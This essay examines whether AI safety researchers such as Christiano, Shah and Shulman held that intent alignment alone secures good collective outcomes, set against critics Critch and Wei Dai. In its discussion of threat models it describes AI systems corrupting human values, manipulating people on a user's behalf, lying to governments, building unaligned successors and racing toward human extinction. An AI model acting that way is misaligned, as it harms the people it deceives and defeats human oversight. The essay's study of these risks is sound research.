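# Did anyone claim that intent alignment is enough for good collective outcomes?

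## What intent alignment is, and what it would mean for it to be enough

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. Much of the research on the dangers of advanced AI aims to build such systems. Even if that research succeeds, and every AI system faithfully tries to serve the person or institution that runs it, the world as a whole might still go badly. Users can want incompatible things, and they can compete in ways that leave all of them worse off.

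Critics have argued since 2020 that intent alignment is not enough. In November of that year, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that progress on aligning one system with one person is "inadequate for ensuring existential safety", and said this concern was about half of his reason for writing. By existential safety, Critch means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to or greater than human extinction in moral significance. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an individual can match a specification of good behaviour perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that even an aligned collective can do damage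 once it encounters human institutions and changing incentives.

The obvious target of these criticisms seems to be Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who gave intent alignment its standard definition and remains its best-known proponent. But he doesn't hold the view they criticize. Replying to Critch's 2020 post, he wrote that he totally agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI. Somebody else may have held that view, or Christiano and others may have held a weaker one that sounds similar. The two sides may also mean different things by "alignment", so the definitions have to come first.

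### Christiano's definition

In April 2018 Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what their employer wants. On this definition, the alignment problem is how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators.

The definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, because A was trying to do what H wants and was mistaken about what that was. (Philosophers would say that the definition holds *de dicto*, because A is aiming at "what H wants" under that description, but fails *de re*, because A isn't aiming at the thing H actually prefers.) Teaching A that H prefers oranges would make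 A a better assistant without making it more aligned.

An aligned system can therefore get a lot wrong. It can misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect because it knows too little about the world, or foresee the side effect and not realise that H would mind. Christiano's list of possible errors also includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, so a system could meet the definition and still cause a catastrophe. He does expect an aligned system to make some effort to find out what H wants. It should decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is, how sure it already is and how much the question would annoy H.

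Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", and the imprecision matters for the dispute. The word "trying" is a problem because we can't infer an AI's aims directly from the objective its developers trained it on, just as we can't conclude that any given human is after reproductive fitness because evolution optimised humans for it. The phrase "what H wants" is a bigger problem. In the discussion under the post, Christiano explained that he meant a hard-to-define idealisation of H's wants, richer than what H wants at the moment. It makes a large difference how much this idealisation includes. If it includes everything H would endorse after long reflection, then an aligned system will also try to keep H out of ruinous races that H would later regret, and the definition will already include a good part of the good outcome.

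Even on the rich reading, intent alignment involves only two parties, an AI system and H. Other people and their AI systems are included only to the extent that H cares about them. Aligning one system with one person or institution is one-to-one alignment, which Critch and others call "single/single". The critics have in mind a many-to-many ("multi/multi") setting, where many people and institutions, each with AI systems, affect one another.

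### Stronger and broader senses of the word

Critch defined alignment as getting an AI system to "try" to do, or "succeed" in doing, what a person or institution wants. He called the "try" version intent alignment and the "succeed" version impact alignment. The apple-buyer is intent aligned but not impact aligned.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, used the same two labels in the same month for something different. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* calls an agent impact-aligned if it takes no actions "that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic", and intent-aligned if the best possible pursuit of its apparent objective would be impact-aligned. Intent alignment implies impact alignment when combined with capability robustness, which means that the agent pursues its objective well even in conditions unlike those of its training. Hubinger's definitions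 refer to "we" where Critch's refer to "the user", so an AI that competently carries out its owner's plan to poison a river is aligned in Critch's sense and misaligned in Hubinger's. From here on, "intent alignment" and "impact alignment" have Critch's meaning.

A much broader sense is older than any of these. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, a page for the reference site Arbital, used the term for the whole study of how to build highly capable AIs so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". People often call this the MIRI or Arbital definition, because Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The definition is broad on purpose. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for making bridges that stay up, and in Yudkowsky's comparison, getting good outcomes is likewise part of the job of building an advanced AI. The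 version of the page last updated in February 2025 keeps the definition.

In this sense, alignment is enough almost by definition, because solving it means knowing how to build systems that produce good outcomes when they run. It might still not be enough, because one group could know how to build such systems without everyone building them that way. Christiano thought the definition was extremely bad for a related reason. Nearly everyone in AI, including people who only make systems more capable, believes their work helps AI produce good outcomes, so nearly everyone would count as working on alignment.

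The debate over terms at *Don't call it AI alignment* includes a middle usage, in which "AI alignment" means the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI. Whether alignment is enough is again an open question under this usage, because the technical side excludes politics and institutions.

No camp used "alignment" in only one sense. A 2014 MIRI paper used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano regarded this as basically his own definition. A sentence like "once alignment is solved, we will be fine" can therefore be nearly a tautology or a bold prediction about world politics, depending on what the writer meant by "alignment".

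### Five claims that sound alike

Even with intent alignment pinned down in the narrow sense, "it is enough" can express several different claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee claim | If every AI system is intent-aligned, the collective outcome is certain to be good | One possible case with aligned systems and a bad outcome |
| Most-of-the-risk claim | Intent alignment would remove most of the danger from AI, though not all of it | Evidence that a large share of the danger would remain |
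| Help-with-the-rest claim | Aligned AI systems would themselves help people solve the problems that alignment leaves open | Reasons to expect the help to be weak, late or unwelcome |
| Scenario claim | A particular story of disaster could not happen if the AI systems in it were intent-aligned | A coherent retelling of that story with aligned systems |
| Priority claim | An additional researcher does more good by working on intent alignment than on coordination or governance | Evidence that the next researcher would add more elsewhere |

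The guarantee claim is the strongest. If aligned systems make a good outcome certain, then alignment removes all of the danger, so the most-of-the-risk claim is true. It also follows that no disaster scenario would still end in disaster if its systems were aligned, so every scenario claim is true as well. A single coherent scenario that ends in disaster even though its systems are aligned throughout would refute the guarantee claim. It would do little to weaken the most-of-the-risk claim, which allows for exceptions.

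The scenario claim and the most-of-the-risk claim are independent. Alignment could remove nine tenths of the risk without preventing the scenario under discussion, or it could prevent that scenario and little else. Showing that many scenarios depend on misaligned systems does support the most-of-the-risk claim, but only to the extent that those scenarios are a fair sample of what could go wrong.

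The claim that intent-aligned AI would help with the remaining problems assumes that some problems remain. It therefore fits naturally with the claim that intent alignment addresses most of the risk, and it is redundant if intent alignment guarantees good outcomes. It doesn't establish either of those claims on its own, because AI could help with the remaining problems without solving them.

The priority claim differs most from the others because it concerns the effect of one more person working on alignment. Even the guarantee claim does not entail it, because companies might solve intent alignment for commercial reasons whatever the next researcher does. When Critch scored research areas in 2020, he rated their helpfulness to existential safety separately from their neglect. He gave interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but his neglect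 score for it fell from 8 in 2015 to a forecast 2 in 2030. The priority claim does not entail the guarantee claim either, because someone who thinks that alignment would remove only a tenth of the danger has good reason to work on it if the other nine tenths look hopeless.

### How good is "good"?

Every claim in the table depends on a standard for outcomes, and people in this dispute use at least three. The lowest is survival, meaning that humanity still exists and has not lost its future. A higher one requires a fair distribution of power as well. The highest requires sound values in the long run, so that people come to understand what is worth wanting without anything corrupting their judgement.

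The higher the standard for a good outcome, the less intent alignment helps to meet it. The middle standard is fairness. An AI that obeys a would-be dictator is intent-aligned under Christiano's definition. If that dictator wins, intent alignment has failed to guarantee fairness, even with only one AI system and no competition. At the highest standard, the operator's own wants can also cause failure. This is why Wei Dai, a longstanding participant in these debates, objected in 2018 to a definition of "alignment" that leaves out understanding and protecting human values.

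The boundaries between these standards are also unclear. Critch's existential safety covers extinction and anything of comparable moral significance, so whether a permanent tyranny falls under existential safety or fairness depends on whether the reader thinks it is as bad as extinction. Someone can consistently accept the most-of-the-risk claim about survival and reject it about long-run values. Two people can therefore disagree about whether alignment is "enough" because one is thinking of extinction and the other of a just society.

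### Two firms and a race

A small game settles the guarantee claim. Two firms in a risky line of business each choose between care and haste, and each hands the choice to an AI agent. The firms choose at the same time and cannot make a binding agreement. Each cell of the table gives the first firm's payoff, then its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| First firm is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
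| First firm is hasty | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first firm's owner wants the highest payoff for the firm. If the rival is careful, haste brings the firm 5 and care brings 3. If the rival is hasty, haste brings 1 and care brings 0. Haste is better either way, so an agent that is trying to do what its owner wants chooses haste. The rival's agent reasons the same way, so both firms get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual haste is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

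Neither agent has betrayed its owner or made a mistake. Even if each agent explained the trap to its owner in advance, the owner would still have to choose "haste", because the owner controls only one of the two choices. Making the agents better at choosing their own firm's move would not help either.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give the general result for games in which each person ("principal") delegates to one machine agent. They measure how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, and how near each agent comes to the best available response to what the others do. Even when every agent scores perfectly on both measures, the principals' loss in the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. In the two-firm game, for example, if the payoff for mutual care rises from 3 to 100 and the payoff for lone haste rises from 5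 to 102, haste is still each firm's better choice whatever its rival does. Both firms still get 1, but each now forgoes 99.

Their welfare measure also distinguishes conflicts of interest from failures to cooperate. If both owners could get their best outcome at once, the average payoff in the original game would be 5. The best average that any actual pair of choices gives is 3, and the equilibrium gives 1. The drop from 5 to 3 comes from a conflict of interest, and no agreement could recover it, because the firms cannot both be the only hasty one. The drop from 3 to 1 comes from a failure to cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that good outcomes in general require four things: agents that share their principals' preferences, agents competent in pursuing them, principals and agents whose interests do not conflict too badly, and agents able to work well together. Intent alignment corresponds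 most closely to the first.

One objection to this conclusion is that a payoff of 1 each is a modest living and therefore good enough. Under the survival standard, the guarantee claim does then hold for these particular payoffs. But if we subtract 100 from each of the two lowest payoffs, mutual haste becomes a disaster for both, and haste is still the better choice against either move. Another objection adopts Hubinger's sense of alignment and calls the hasty agents misaligned because "we" would judge haste to be bad. The game is then no counterexample, but the claim under discussion has changed, because "intent-aligned" no longer means that the system is trying to do what its user wants.

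So the guarantee claim is false, but the game doesn't affect the other four. The most-of-the-risk claim depends on how much of the real danger from AI has this structure, which the game doesn't measure. The game can't test the help-with-the-rest claim because it assumes there are no binding agreements, and whether aligned AI systems could bring about such agreements for their users is among the things in dispute. A scenario claim has to be checked against its own story, in which the machines may well be doing things that no owner wants. And the payoffs of two imaginary firms are not evidence about what the next researcher should work on.

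### Telling who held which claim

These claims are so similar that it is easy to attribute the wrong one to someone. The three available kinds of evidence differ a good deal in strength.

The best evidence of what a person believed is what they said outright, as long as we stick to the claim they made and the standard of "good" they stated. For example, someone who says "Alignment would prevent most extinction scenarios" has not claimed that alignment would lead to a just society.

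The premises an argument needs are weaker evidence of its author's beliefs than the author's own statements. If someone argues that aligned AI advisers would prevent a certain disaster by warning governments in time, the argument needs the help-with-the-rest claim, at least for that disaster, whether or not the author states it. It does not need the guarantee claim. People also leave gaps in their arguments, and a critic who fills a gap with the strongest available premise may attribute to the author a belief the author never held.

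Choice of work is the weakest evidence that someone holds any of the five claims. People pick research topics because of their training or taste, or because a problem looks tractable, and someone could spend a whole career on intent alignment and reject all five. Christiano had made intent alignment the centre of his research, but in the 2018 discussion of his definition he wrote that he did not think it obvious that alignment was a higher priority than the problems his definition left out, or than other aspects of safety.

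## The view that intent alignment is one part of a larger problem

Christiano's 2018 remark was one of several like it. Between 2018 and 2021, he and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of the field, repeatedly described intent alignment as one part of a larger problem. They didn't always mean the same larger problem, and they sometimes ranked its parts in terms that critics could object to.

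### What a decomposition claims

Someone who decomposes a problem names several smaller problems and claims that solving all of them would solve the big one. A critic can challenge that claim by describing a disaster that happens even though all the smaller problems have been solved. A disaster that happens when only one of them has been solved is not an objection, because the others are on the list to prevent such disasters.

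Solving alignment would be enough if it were one of several alternative routes to a good future, but not if it is one of several necessary steps. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano described his map of research approaches as "an or of ands", meaning that any of several routes could lead to success, but all the steps in that route have to work. Boxes and lines on a slide look the same for steps and alternatives, so we have to rely on what the author says about them.

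Someone can think that one step is by far the most valuable to work on and still deny that it is enough. Suppose a good outcome needs three independent steps, with invented chances of success of 50% for aligning AI, 90% for making it competent, and 60% for handling its effects on society. The chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 27%. Making alignment certain would raise this to 54%, compared with 45% for handling the social effects and 30% for competence. Alignment is therefore the best single step to fix in this example, but fixing it still leaves a 46% chance of failure.

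Dividing a problem into parts also implies a weaker claim, that the parts are independent enough for different people to work on them separately. This can be false even if the parts together cover the whole problem, for instance if the way engineers build aligned systems determines how hard it is for society to cope with them.

### From two parts to three

Christiano wrote his 2018 definition partly to separate alignment from other problems, such as understanding what humans want. When the post reappeared later that year as part of a series, Shah used the distinction to split the goal of building AI systems that do what we want into two parts. Motivation means getting the system to try to do what we want, and competence means making it able to succeed.

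Researchers had been dividing the same goal differently, into defining the behaviour you want and then optimising for it. Shah thought this made small errors dangerous, since optimising hard for a slightly wrong definition can have very bad results. He thought a well-motivated but clumsy system would be more likely to make small mistakes. He also pointed out that humans can already have the right motivation. He could imagine a person trying to help him, but not one who knew the optimal behaviour for his goals.

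But getting AI systems to do what we want is a smaller goal than making the future go well. If both of Shah's parts succeed for every user, every user gets impact alignment, but the two racing firms from the payoff table still end up with mutual haste. Shah acknowledged the gap when Wei Dai pressed him on it. He suspected that Wei Dai had been talking about making the future go well, while he had been talking about getting AIs to do what we want, and he said most of the problems Wei Dai raised fell outside his topic.

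Christiano put the larger goal at the top. In October Christiano (2019), in *AI alignment landscape*, posted the overview slide from a talk he had given at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. The talk itself appeared the following April. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, placed "make AI go well" at the top of a tree with three main branches:

- make AI aligned
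  - reduce the alignment tax
  - pay the alignment tax
- make AI competent
- cope with the impacts of AI

The alignment tax is the money, speed or capability one gives up by insisting that a system be aligned. Researchers can reduce it by finding ways to align systems that sacrifice less, and companies and governments can arrange to accept whatever loss remains. The lower levels of the tree cover the technical work in more detail, and Christiano highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time. In the talk he said that intent alignment "might be the minimal thing you want out of your AI", since the system is at least trying, which suggests that he thought more would be needed.

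Shah commented under Christiano's slide that policy work appears in two places, since some of it helps people pay the alignment tax and some helps them handle AI's impacts. He expected that handling the impacts would take extra work too, though perhaps not technical work. He broadly agreed with the picture and added that the major technical problem for long-term safety was how to get powerful AI systems that try to do what we want. This ranking covers only technical problems, so it leaves open how alignment compares with problems that need other kinds of work.

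Jack Koch adapted Christiano's tree diagram for a 2020 overview of the field and concluded from it that making AI aligned is not sufficient for making AI go well. Koch also moved alignment under a wider heading, "delegation", which Critch and his coauthor David Krueger had proposed because it makes sense for many people and many AI systems at once.

One weakness of the diagram as an answer to the critics is that its coping branch is close to a catch-all. Anything that goes wrong while AI systems are aligned and competent will count as an impact that somebody failed to cope with. This makes the diagram's coverage easy to defend, but it doesn't show how hard coping is. Someone could accept the whole diagram whether they think nine tenths of the danger lies in that branch or hardly any of it. So the diagram is inconsistent with the guarantee claim and neutral on the most-of-the-risk claim.

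### The answers of late 2020

In his reply to Critch's November 2020 post, Christiano agreed that there are "many important problems in the world even if we can align AI" and asked which risks of the many-to-many setting Critch thought technical research could address.

Christiano also valued two kinds of work outside alignment. He thought that improving institutions directly, in anticipation of the changes AI will bring, was among the most important things anyone could do to make the world better. He also thought that making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society in a good direction was among the most important kinds of research, other than alignment, for improving AI's impact. When another commenter asked why anyone would put all their hopes on solving alignment, Christiano said he didn't think he was arguing for that. He wanted to know why Critch thought the alternative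 was so much more important, even before considering how few people worked on it.

Christiano did disagree on particular points. Critch worried that a world full of aligned systems would become too complicated for humans to follow or hold to account. Christiano suggested building AI systems to represent people's interests in understanding and changing the structure of society, and observed that building these looked like one-to-one alignment again. This suggestion is an example of the help-with-the-rest claim. Christiano later argued that one of Critch's disaster stories, about a "production web" of automated companies, was really about misaligned systems.

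Shah gave a fuller statement in December 2020, in feedback that Koch added to the overview. He wasn't speaking for Christiano, he said, but he thought they had similar views. He made four points:

1. One-to-one alignment "does not guarantee that AI goes well". All sorts of other issues can arise, including the ones Critch and Krueger had described.
2. He and others focus on it because it is a crisp technical problem that people can work on in advance. You train a system in some environment and want to be sure that it isn't trying to hurt you. This depends much less than the other problems do on what governments do or on how attitudes to AI change.
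3. A solution would help a great deal in the many-to-many setting. If you care about fairness among many parties, for example, it would help to have a way of building an AI that aims for the human conception of fairness.
4. Governments, courts, police, antitrust authorities and other existing institutions seem better suited than technical research to handle what one-to-one alignment leaves over. Shah was much better at technical work, so he did technical work. He still thought the rest obviously important and supported the people doing it, usually under the name of AI governance.

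Shah denies outright that intent alignment guarantees good collective outcomes, but he claims it would help with the rest of the problem. He works on alignment because he thinks the problem is tractable and he is suited to it. Neither reason implies that alignment would remove any particular share of the danger.

The fairness example is weak because an AI that does what its operator wants will aim for fairness only if the operator does, and in a race the operators may not. Shah guessed that Critch would disagree most with the appeal to existing institutions, and said he wasn't totally sure why. Critch had given a reason in the November post: he doubted that human legal norms were developed enough to manage a global economy full of powerful, individually aligned AI systems. If Critch is right, the coping branch may fail even if alignment goes well. That would mean Shah underestimated how hard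 the remaining problems are, but not that he claimed solving alignment would make them go away.

### The other risks Christiano named in 2021

In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If people failed at alignment as badly as possible, he would expect to lose nearly everything. He called misalignment one of the worst problems there is, but still a minority of the ways humanity will fall short of its potential. He thought misalignment was maybe half of the total risk in the early period when AI takes over cognitive work from humans.

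On that estimate, perfect intent alignment would leave about half of the risk of the transition. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about "most of the risk" if "risk" means losing humanity's long-run potential. It is easier to reconcile if "risk" means extinction, because Christiano said that the other dangers that worried him most were largely ones in which humanity survives and then does something it would once have regarded as a mistake.

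One group of risks comes from the speed of change and does not require misaligned AI. Christiano expects AI to accelerate everything, so that decades' worth of change happens in a few years, and later in a few months. A destructive nuclear war that might have been centuries away could then happen soon after AI arrives. It would look to outside observers as if AI had started a war, though for the AI systems it would be one of many coordination problems over what amounted to generations of change. Christiano compared this with asking whether nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution. He found it reasonable to attribute risks in this way, but thought these were mostly problems for the later civilisation to deal with.

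Christiano was more frightened that AI could lead people to the wrong values early on, before AI systems are competent enough to be of much help. Humanity is still working out what it wants, how people should live together and what to do with the universe. AI will change how people discuss and think about these questions, and it could expose them to much better rhetoric and argument than any human has produced. People's ways of making up their minds developed in response to human arguments and may not work against stronger ones. Christiano said that if a world with AI and a world without it converged on different views of what is good, he would be scared and wouldn't know which was right. There may also be no chance to correct a mistake, because a society that has gone down a bad path is content with where it has ended up, and nobody outside it can point out the error.

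AI could also contribute to other catastrophes without being used as a weapon. It might help start a war that then escalates, or weaken humanity's response to a sudden change in its circumstances.

Christiano credited Wei Dai with arguing that humanity could survive and still go wrong, and with trying to keep people from forgetting that risk. The two had debated it at length under the 2018 definition, and their exchange contains the strongest evidence that proponents of intent alignment treated it as the most important part of the problem.

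### "Much less urgent"

In the 2018 post, Christiano preferred his narrow definition of alignment because broader ones included many subproblems that he thought were "much less urgent" and would probably need totally different techniques. Needing different techniques is a good reason to name problems separately, but how urgent they are is a judgement about importance, and Christiano used it to support a definition.

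Wei Dai objected that moving problems out of "alignment" and into "competence" implied that they mattered less. Wei Dai thought two of these problems were both crucial and urgent: helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Wei Dai liked separating motivation from competence as a way to break up a large problem, but denied that this also separated urgent problems from non-urgent ones. Even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt to Wei Dai like agreeing with Christiano's priorities.

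Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he shouldn't have written that sentence. He still wanted to discuss the problems separately, because they are conceptually different and people can disagree about their relative importance. His remark that alignment wasn't obviously the higher priority comes from the same reply. He later proposed "beneficial AI" as a name for AI that has good consequences, with "alignment" for the narrower problem. Wei Dai thought this was the best choice on the merits, if everyone could agree to switch.

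Christiano didn't take back the ranking itself. He wrote in the same discussion that he did think motivation contained the most urgent or important part, and that he felt comfortable saying so, though he could hedge more. He promised to soften the post but then decided that its language basically reflected what he had meant, and the phrase "much less urgent" is still there. He also said that other high-priority problems lay outside alignment. He preferred a narrow definition that contained one high-priority problem to a broad one that mixed important and not-so-important problems.

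### Whether aligned AI could corrupt human values

The two also disagreed about how dangerous the excluded problems were. Wei Dai's main example was that AI systems might corrupt human values while sincerely trying to help. Machine learning systems often fail in conditions unlike their training, and on "adversarial examples", which are inputs that exploit their weaknesses. Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Aligned AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them new options that parts of their motivation can't resist, like stronger forms of video game or social media addiction. While looking for ways to make the world better for people, it might in effect search for cases where their judgement fails. It might also, at their request, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

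In these cases, the AI is always trying to do what its user wants. If "what the user wants" includes not being corrupted, the AI has made a mistake, but it is still aligned. Wei Dai also described a case in which the AI makes no mistake. The AI is aligned with Alice, who stands to gain by manipulating Bob, and its alignment won't stop her from using it to manipulate him.

Christiano agreed that value corruption was a real problem and gave a version of the case for worrying about it. Human values may be very sensitive to changes in people's environment, perhaps so sensitive that one generation's changes could halve the value of the future. He thought it perhaps 50% likely that AI would speed up those changes far more than it sped up our understanding of how to prevent the damage. In that case, a lot would depend on how good our understanding already was when AI arrived.

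He had doubts about this case. He thought people who cared about the problem could protect themselves by keeping their reflection apart from the competitive world. At the extreme, a person would think things over in isolation, at their own pace, and take control of their resources only when ready. Alignment would make this much easier. He thought the trouble in most practical situations was that people don't care whether their values drift, and research into preventing drift wouldn't change that. Wei Dai replied that if people don't care, the designers of AI have more influence over how values change, so research into how to use that influence well could be worth more.

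If Christiano is right that people don't care, the danger would remain even if AI were aligned. Indifference makes research into value drift less worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce the drift, and it gives people less reason to use the protection that alignment would offer.

Christiano and Wei Dai gave very different estimates. Christiano put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years (a measure that allows for events speeding up) at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. Taking a third of 20% gives an expected loss of a little under 7%, or roughly 0.3% a year. He thought other ways of influencing society's values were perhaps ten times less cost-effective to work on. Wei Dai considered value corruption by well-motivated AI about as dangerous as badly motivated AI, and put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI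 arrived in that period.

Wei Dai also took the factor of ten to mean that Christiano expected value corruption to reduce the value of the future by only 2%, and asked how that fit with most people not caring about it. Christiano answered that he had been estimating cost-effectiveness, not the total value at risk. His statement was close to the priority claim, but Wei Dai, a careful reader who had discussed the subject with him before, took it as a statement about how much danger there was. It wouldn't be surprising if other readers with less context made the same mistake.

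### Shah's defence of motivation as the urgent part

Shah had written that the split between motivation and competence isolates "the major, urgent difficulty" in one subproblem. A system that tries to do what we want will make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He allowed that it still could, for example by building an unaligned successor. When Wei Dai objected, Shah said he would probably defend the claim. A well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help us to understand our values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until we did. He was less optimistic about defending people's values against manipulation, which probably takes great competence, but he thought that problem further away. (Later in the discussion he said he didn't like that reason and was confused about the topic.)

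Wei Dai answered that realising you should help is much easier than actually helping, and that an AI can't tell which actions are high-impact without some idea of what matters. For people who care only about preventing suffering, for example, almost anything they do other than trying to stop the colonisation of space might count as an irreversible loss. Shah had a more modest idea, that an AI could ask before doing anything a human would find crazy, just as most employees have a sense of what they should clear with their manager. Wei Dai didn't think asking was safe either, because a human is like a badly designed AI full of security holes, and questions from a much more powerful system might corrupt the person who answers them.

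One of Shah's answers concerned metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions get solved. He thought that if the people who operate AI agree that humanity needs to make progress on this, a well-motivated AI would be fine, because it would defer to them and help them deliberate. If they don't agree, he was very pessimistic that the AI would help anyway. He therefore saw it as a problem of social coordination. If people reached that agreement and also built a well-motivated AI, he wrote, "I think that would be sufficient." This is the closest he came in this exchange to saying that alignment is enough, but he also required a social agreement that alignment doesn't supply.

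Shah was weakly optimistic that people would manage to coordinate on such problems. Wei Dai asked why the same optimism didn't make the motivation problem less urgent too, since people could coordinate to delay AI until somebody solved it. Shah replied that delaying AI means interfering with a process already under way, whereas nobody would have to fight established norms about how to use advanced AI, because there are none. He also thought people find it easier to accept limits on their future selves. They might agree to put off colonising space, for instance, if automation is about to give them lives of leisure.

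These are guesses about politics, and Shah said he was quite uncertain about the whole area. But his ranking depended on them. He said he would put more effort into strategy and governance if he were much less hopeful about coordination.

### What the ranking amounts to

Christiano and Shah said that intent alignment was the most urgent part of the problem, but they did not expect the rest to resolve itself. Shah held that a good outcome depended on agreement among people, and Christiano called work on how values change a leading contender for what he would work on if alignment came to seem unappealing.

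The exchange gives some support to a limited version of the most-of-the-risk claim, particularly for Shah. His remark about extinction suggests he thought good motivation would remove much of that danger, but the remark doesn't address long-run values, which were Wei Dai's main worry. Christiano's 2021 estimate that misalignment was about half of the risk of the transition is compatible with both concerns. It doesn't show that he had changed his mind since 2018, because his earlier factor of ten measured the return on work, not the size of the danger.

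Wei Dai also had a practical complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone having claimed that intent alignment guarantees good outcomes. Wei Dai estimated that about 20 people were then working full-time on AI motivation and nobody on value corruption, and argued that if respected researchers kept saying that motivation contained the most urgent part of the problem, newcomers might never look into value corruption long enough to form their own view. Christiano agreed that he should be more careful.

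## The strongest claims made for what intent alignment would achieve

Others went further than Christiano and Shah, most boldly in the comments on a 2021 post by Critch. The post contained several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or system being the cause. In the main one, automated companies trade with one another in a "production web" and gradually use up what humans need to live. Critch offered the stories as a reason to study interactions among many people and many AI systems. Several readers replied that the disasters depended on badly aligned AI.

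### Honest advisers and frightened leaders

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, wrote that "good one-to-one alignment basically blocks the scenarios above", referring to Critch's stories. Later in the same exchange he made a broader claim, that reasonably effective alignment methods "seem to eliminate a supermajority of the risk". He had in mind a modest kind of alignment, in which the AI tries to help you and doesn't lie to you or murder you.

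His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't blatantly lie to it about the coming extermination of humanity.
2. Superintelligent advisers therefore tell the leaders of the major powers what conflict or unregulated AI havens would probably lead to, which is the death of those leaders and of everyone else. Companies and others who can get governments to act hear the same thing.
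3. Within each country, the advisers help the government to spot and suppress any AI company or product that tries to overthrow it.
4. Between countries, a handful of actors have enough power to force a slowdown or some other remedy. They are few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to pay a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.
5. They want to survive, so they do it.

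To support the last step, Shulman pointed out that these powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He thought the situation would be more like avoiding nuclear war than like cutting carbon emissions out of concern for the whole world.

As evidence that power is concentrated, Shulman gave round figures for economic output as of 2021. The United States had more than $20 trillion, the United States with its NATO allies and Japan more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. By these figures, the two blocs together have about 42% of the total. But the world total seems to be adjusted for differences in prices between countries, while China's figure seems to use market exchange rates. World output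 at market exchange rates was about $85 trillion in 2020, which would put the two blocs' share nearer two thirds. Shulman added that AI and computing are even more concentrated, which matters more to his argument than total output does.

The appeal to survival works better for some dangers than for others. In the two-firm game, haste stayed the better choice even when mutual haste was disastrous. Shulman describes a different game, in which one party's haste is enough to kill everyone, including that party. Suppose each side gets 3 if both are careful and −100 if either is hasty. If one side is careful, the other does best by being careful too, so two careful powers have no reason to change course, and an adviser who explains this to both of them is useful. If disaster is only possible, and being first brings a large prize, some leaders may still gamble.

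Shulman wrote that the US and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He expected his argument to hold under fairly large shifts in the balance of power, but he made an exception for small actors. If AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers could stop them, he thought there would be too many parties to bargain with.

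The argument also requires competence, which intent alignment doesn't provide. Like the apple-buyer, an aligned adviser can still be wrong. Shulman's advisers are superintelligent as well as honest, so he assumes they are good at the forecasts that matter. Governments need aligned AI as much as companies do, because an aligned system in a company's head office won't warn a president whose own adviser is unreliable.

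### Shulman's supermajority and Critch's 10%

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race to the bottom in giving up human control over AI. Shulman answered without giving a percentage. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more, meaning one in which each culture gradually gives up control over its technology until humanity unintentionally goes extinct. He put the chance of a "unipolar" takeover, in which a single power seizes the world, at around 3% at most. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over roughly the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

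These estimates don't flatly contradict Shulman, because Critch's 10% covers every way such a race could go, including races with badly aligned AI. Shulman thought it quite possible that a "robot rebellion" would involve software from more than one company or country. One party might release rogue systems that win because they avoid the alignment tax, or an alignment failure might spread from a leading company's software. Alignment would prevent such disasters even though they involve many parties.

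If we assume for illustration that Critch's figures are exact, don't overlap and cover all the risk, the total is 13 percentage points. If Shulman's supermajority means two thirds, alignment has to remove about 8.7 of them. Preventing every unipolar takeover removes 3, so alignment would also have to remove about 5.7 of the 10 points that come from races. Someone could accept both Critch's 10% and Shulman's supermajority if they thought that a little over half of the dangerous races depend on misaligned AI.

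Critch expected more of the danger to remain. He described a faction within one culture that cares more about efficient business than about human values. The faction grows so gradually that leaders never see a reason to meet and bargain over it, and rival cultures copy it to keep up. Its members endanger humanity even though their technology remains aligned with them. Shulman's advisers would not help if the change were too subtle for anyone to act on in time.

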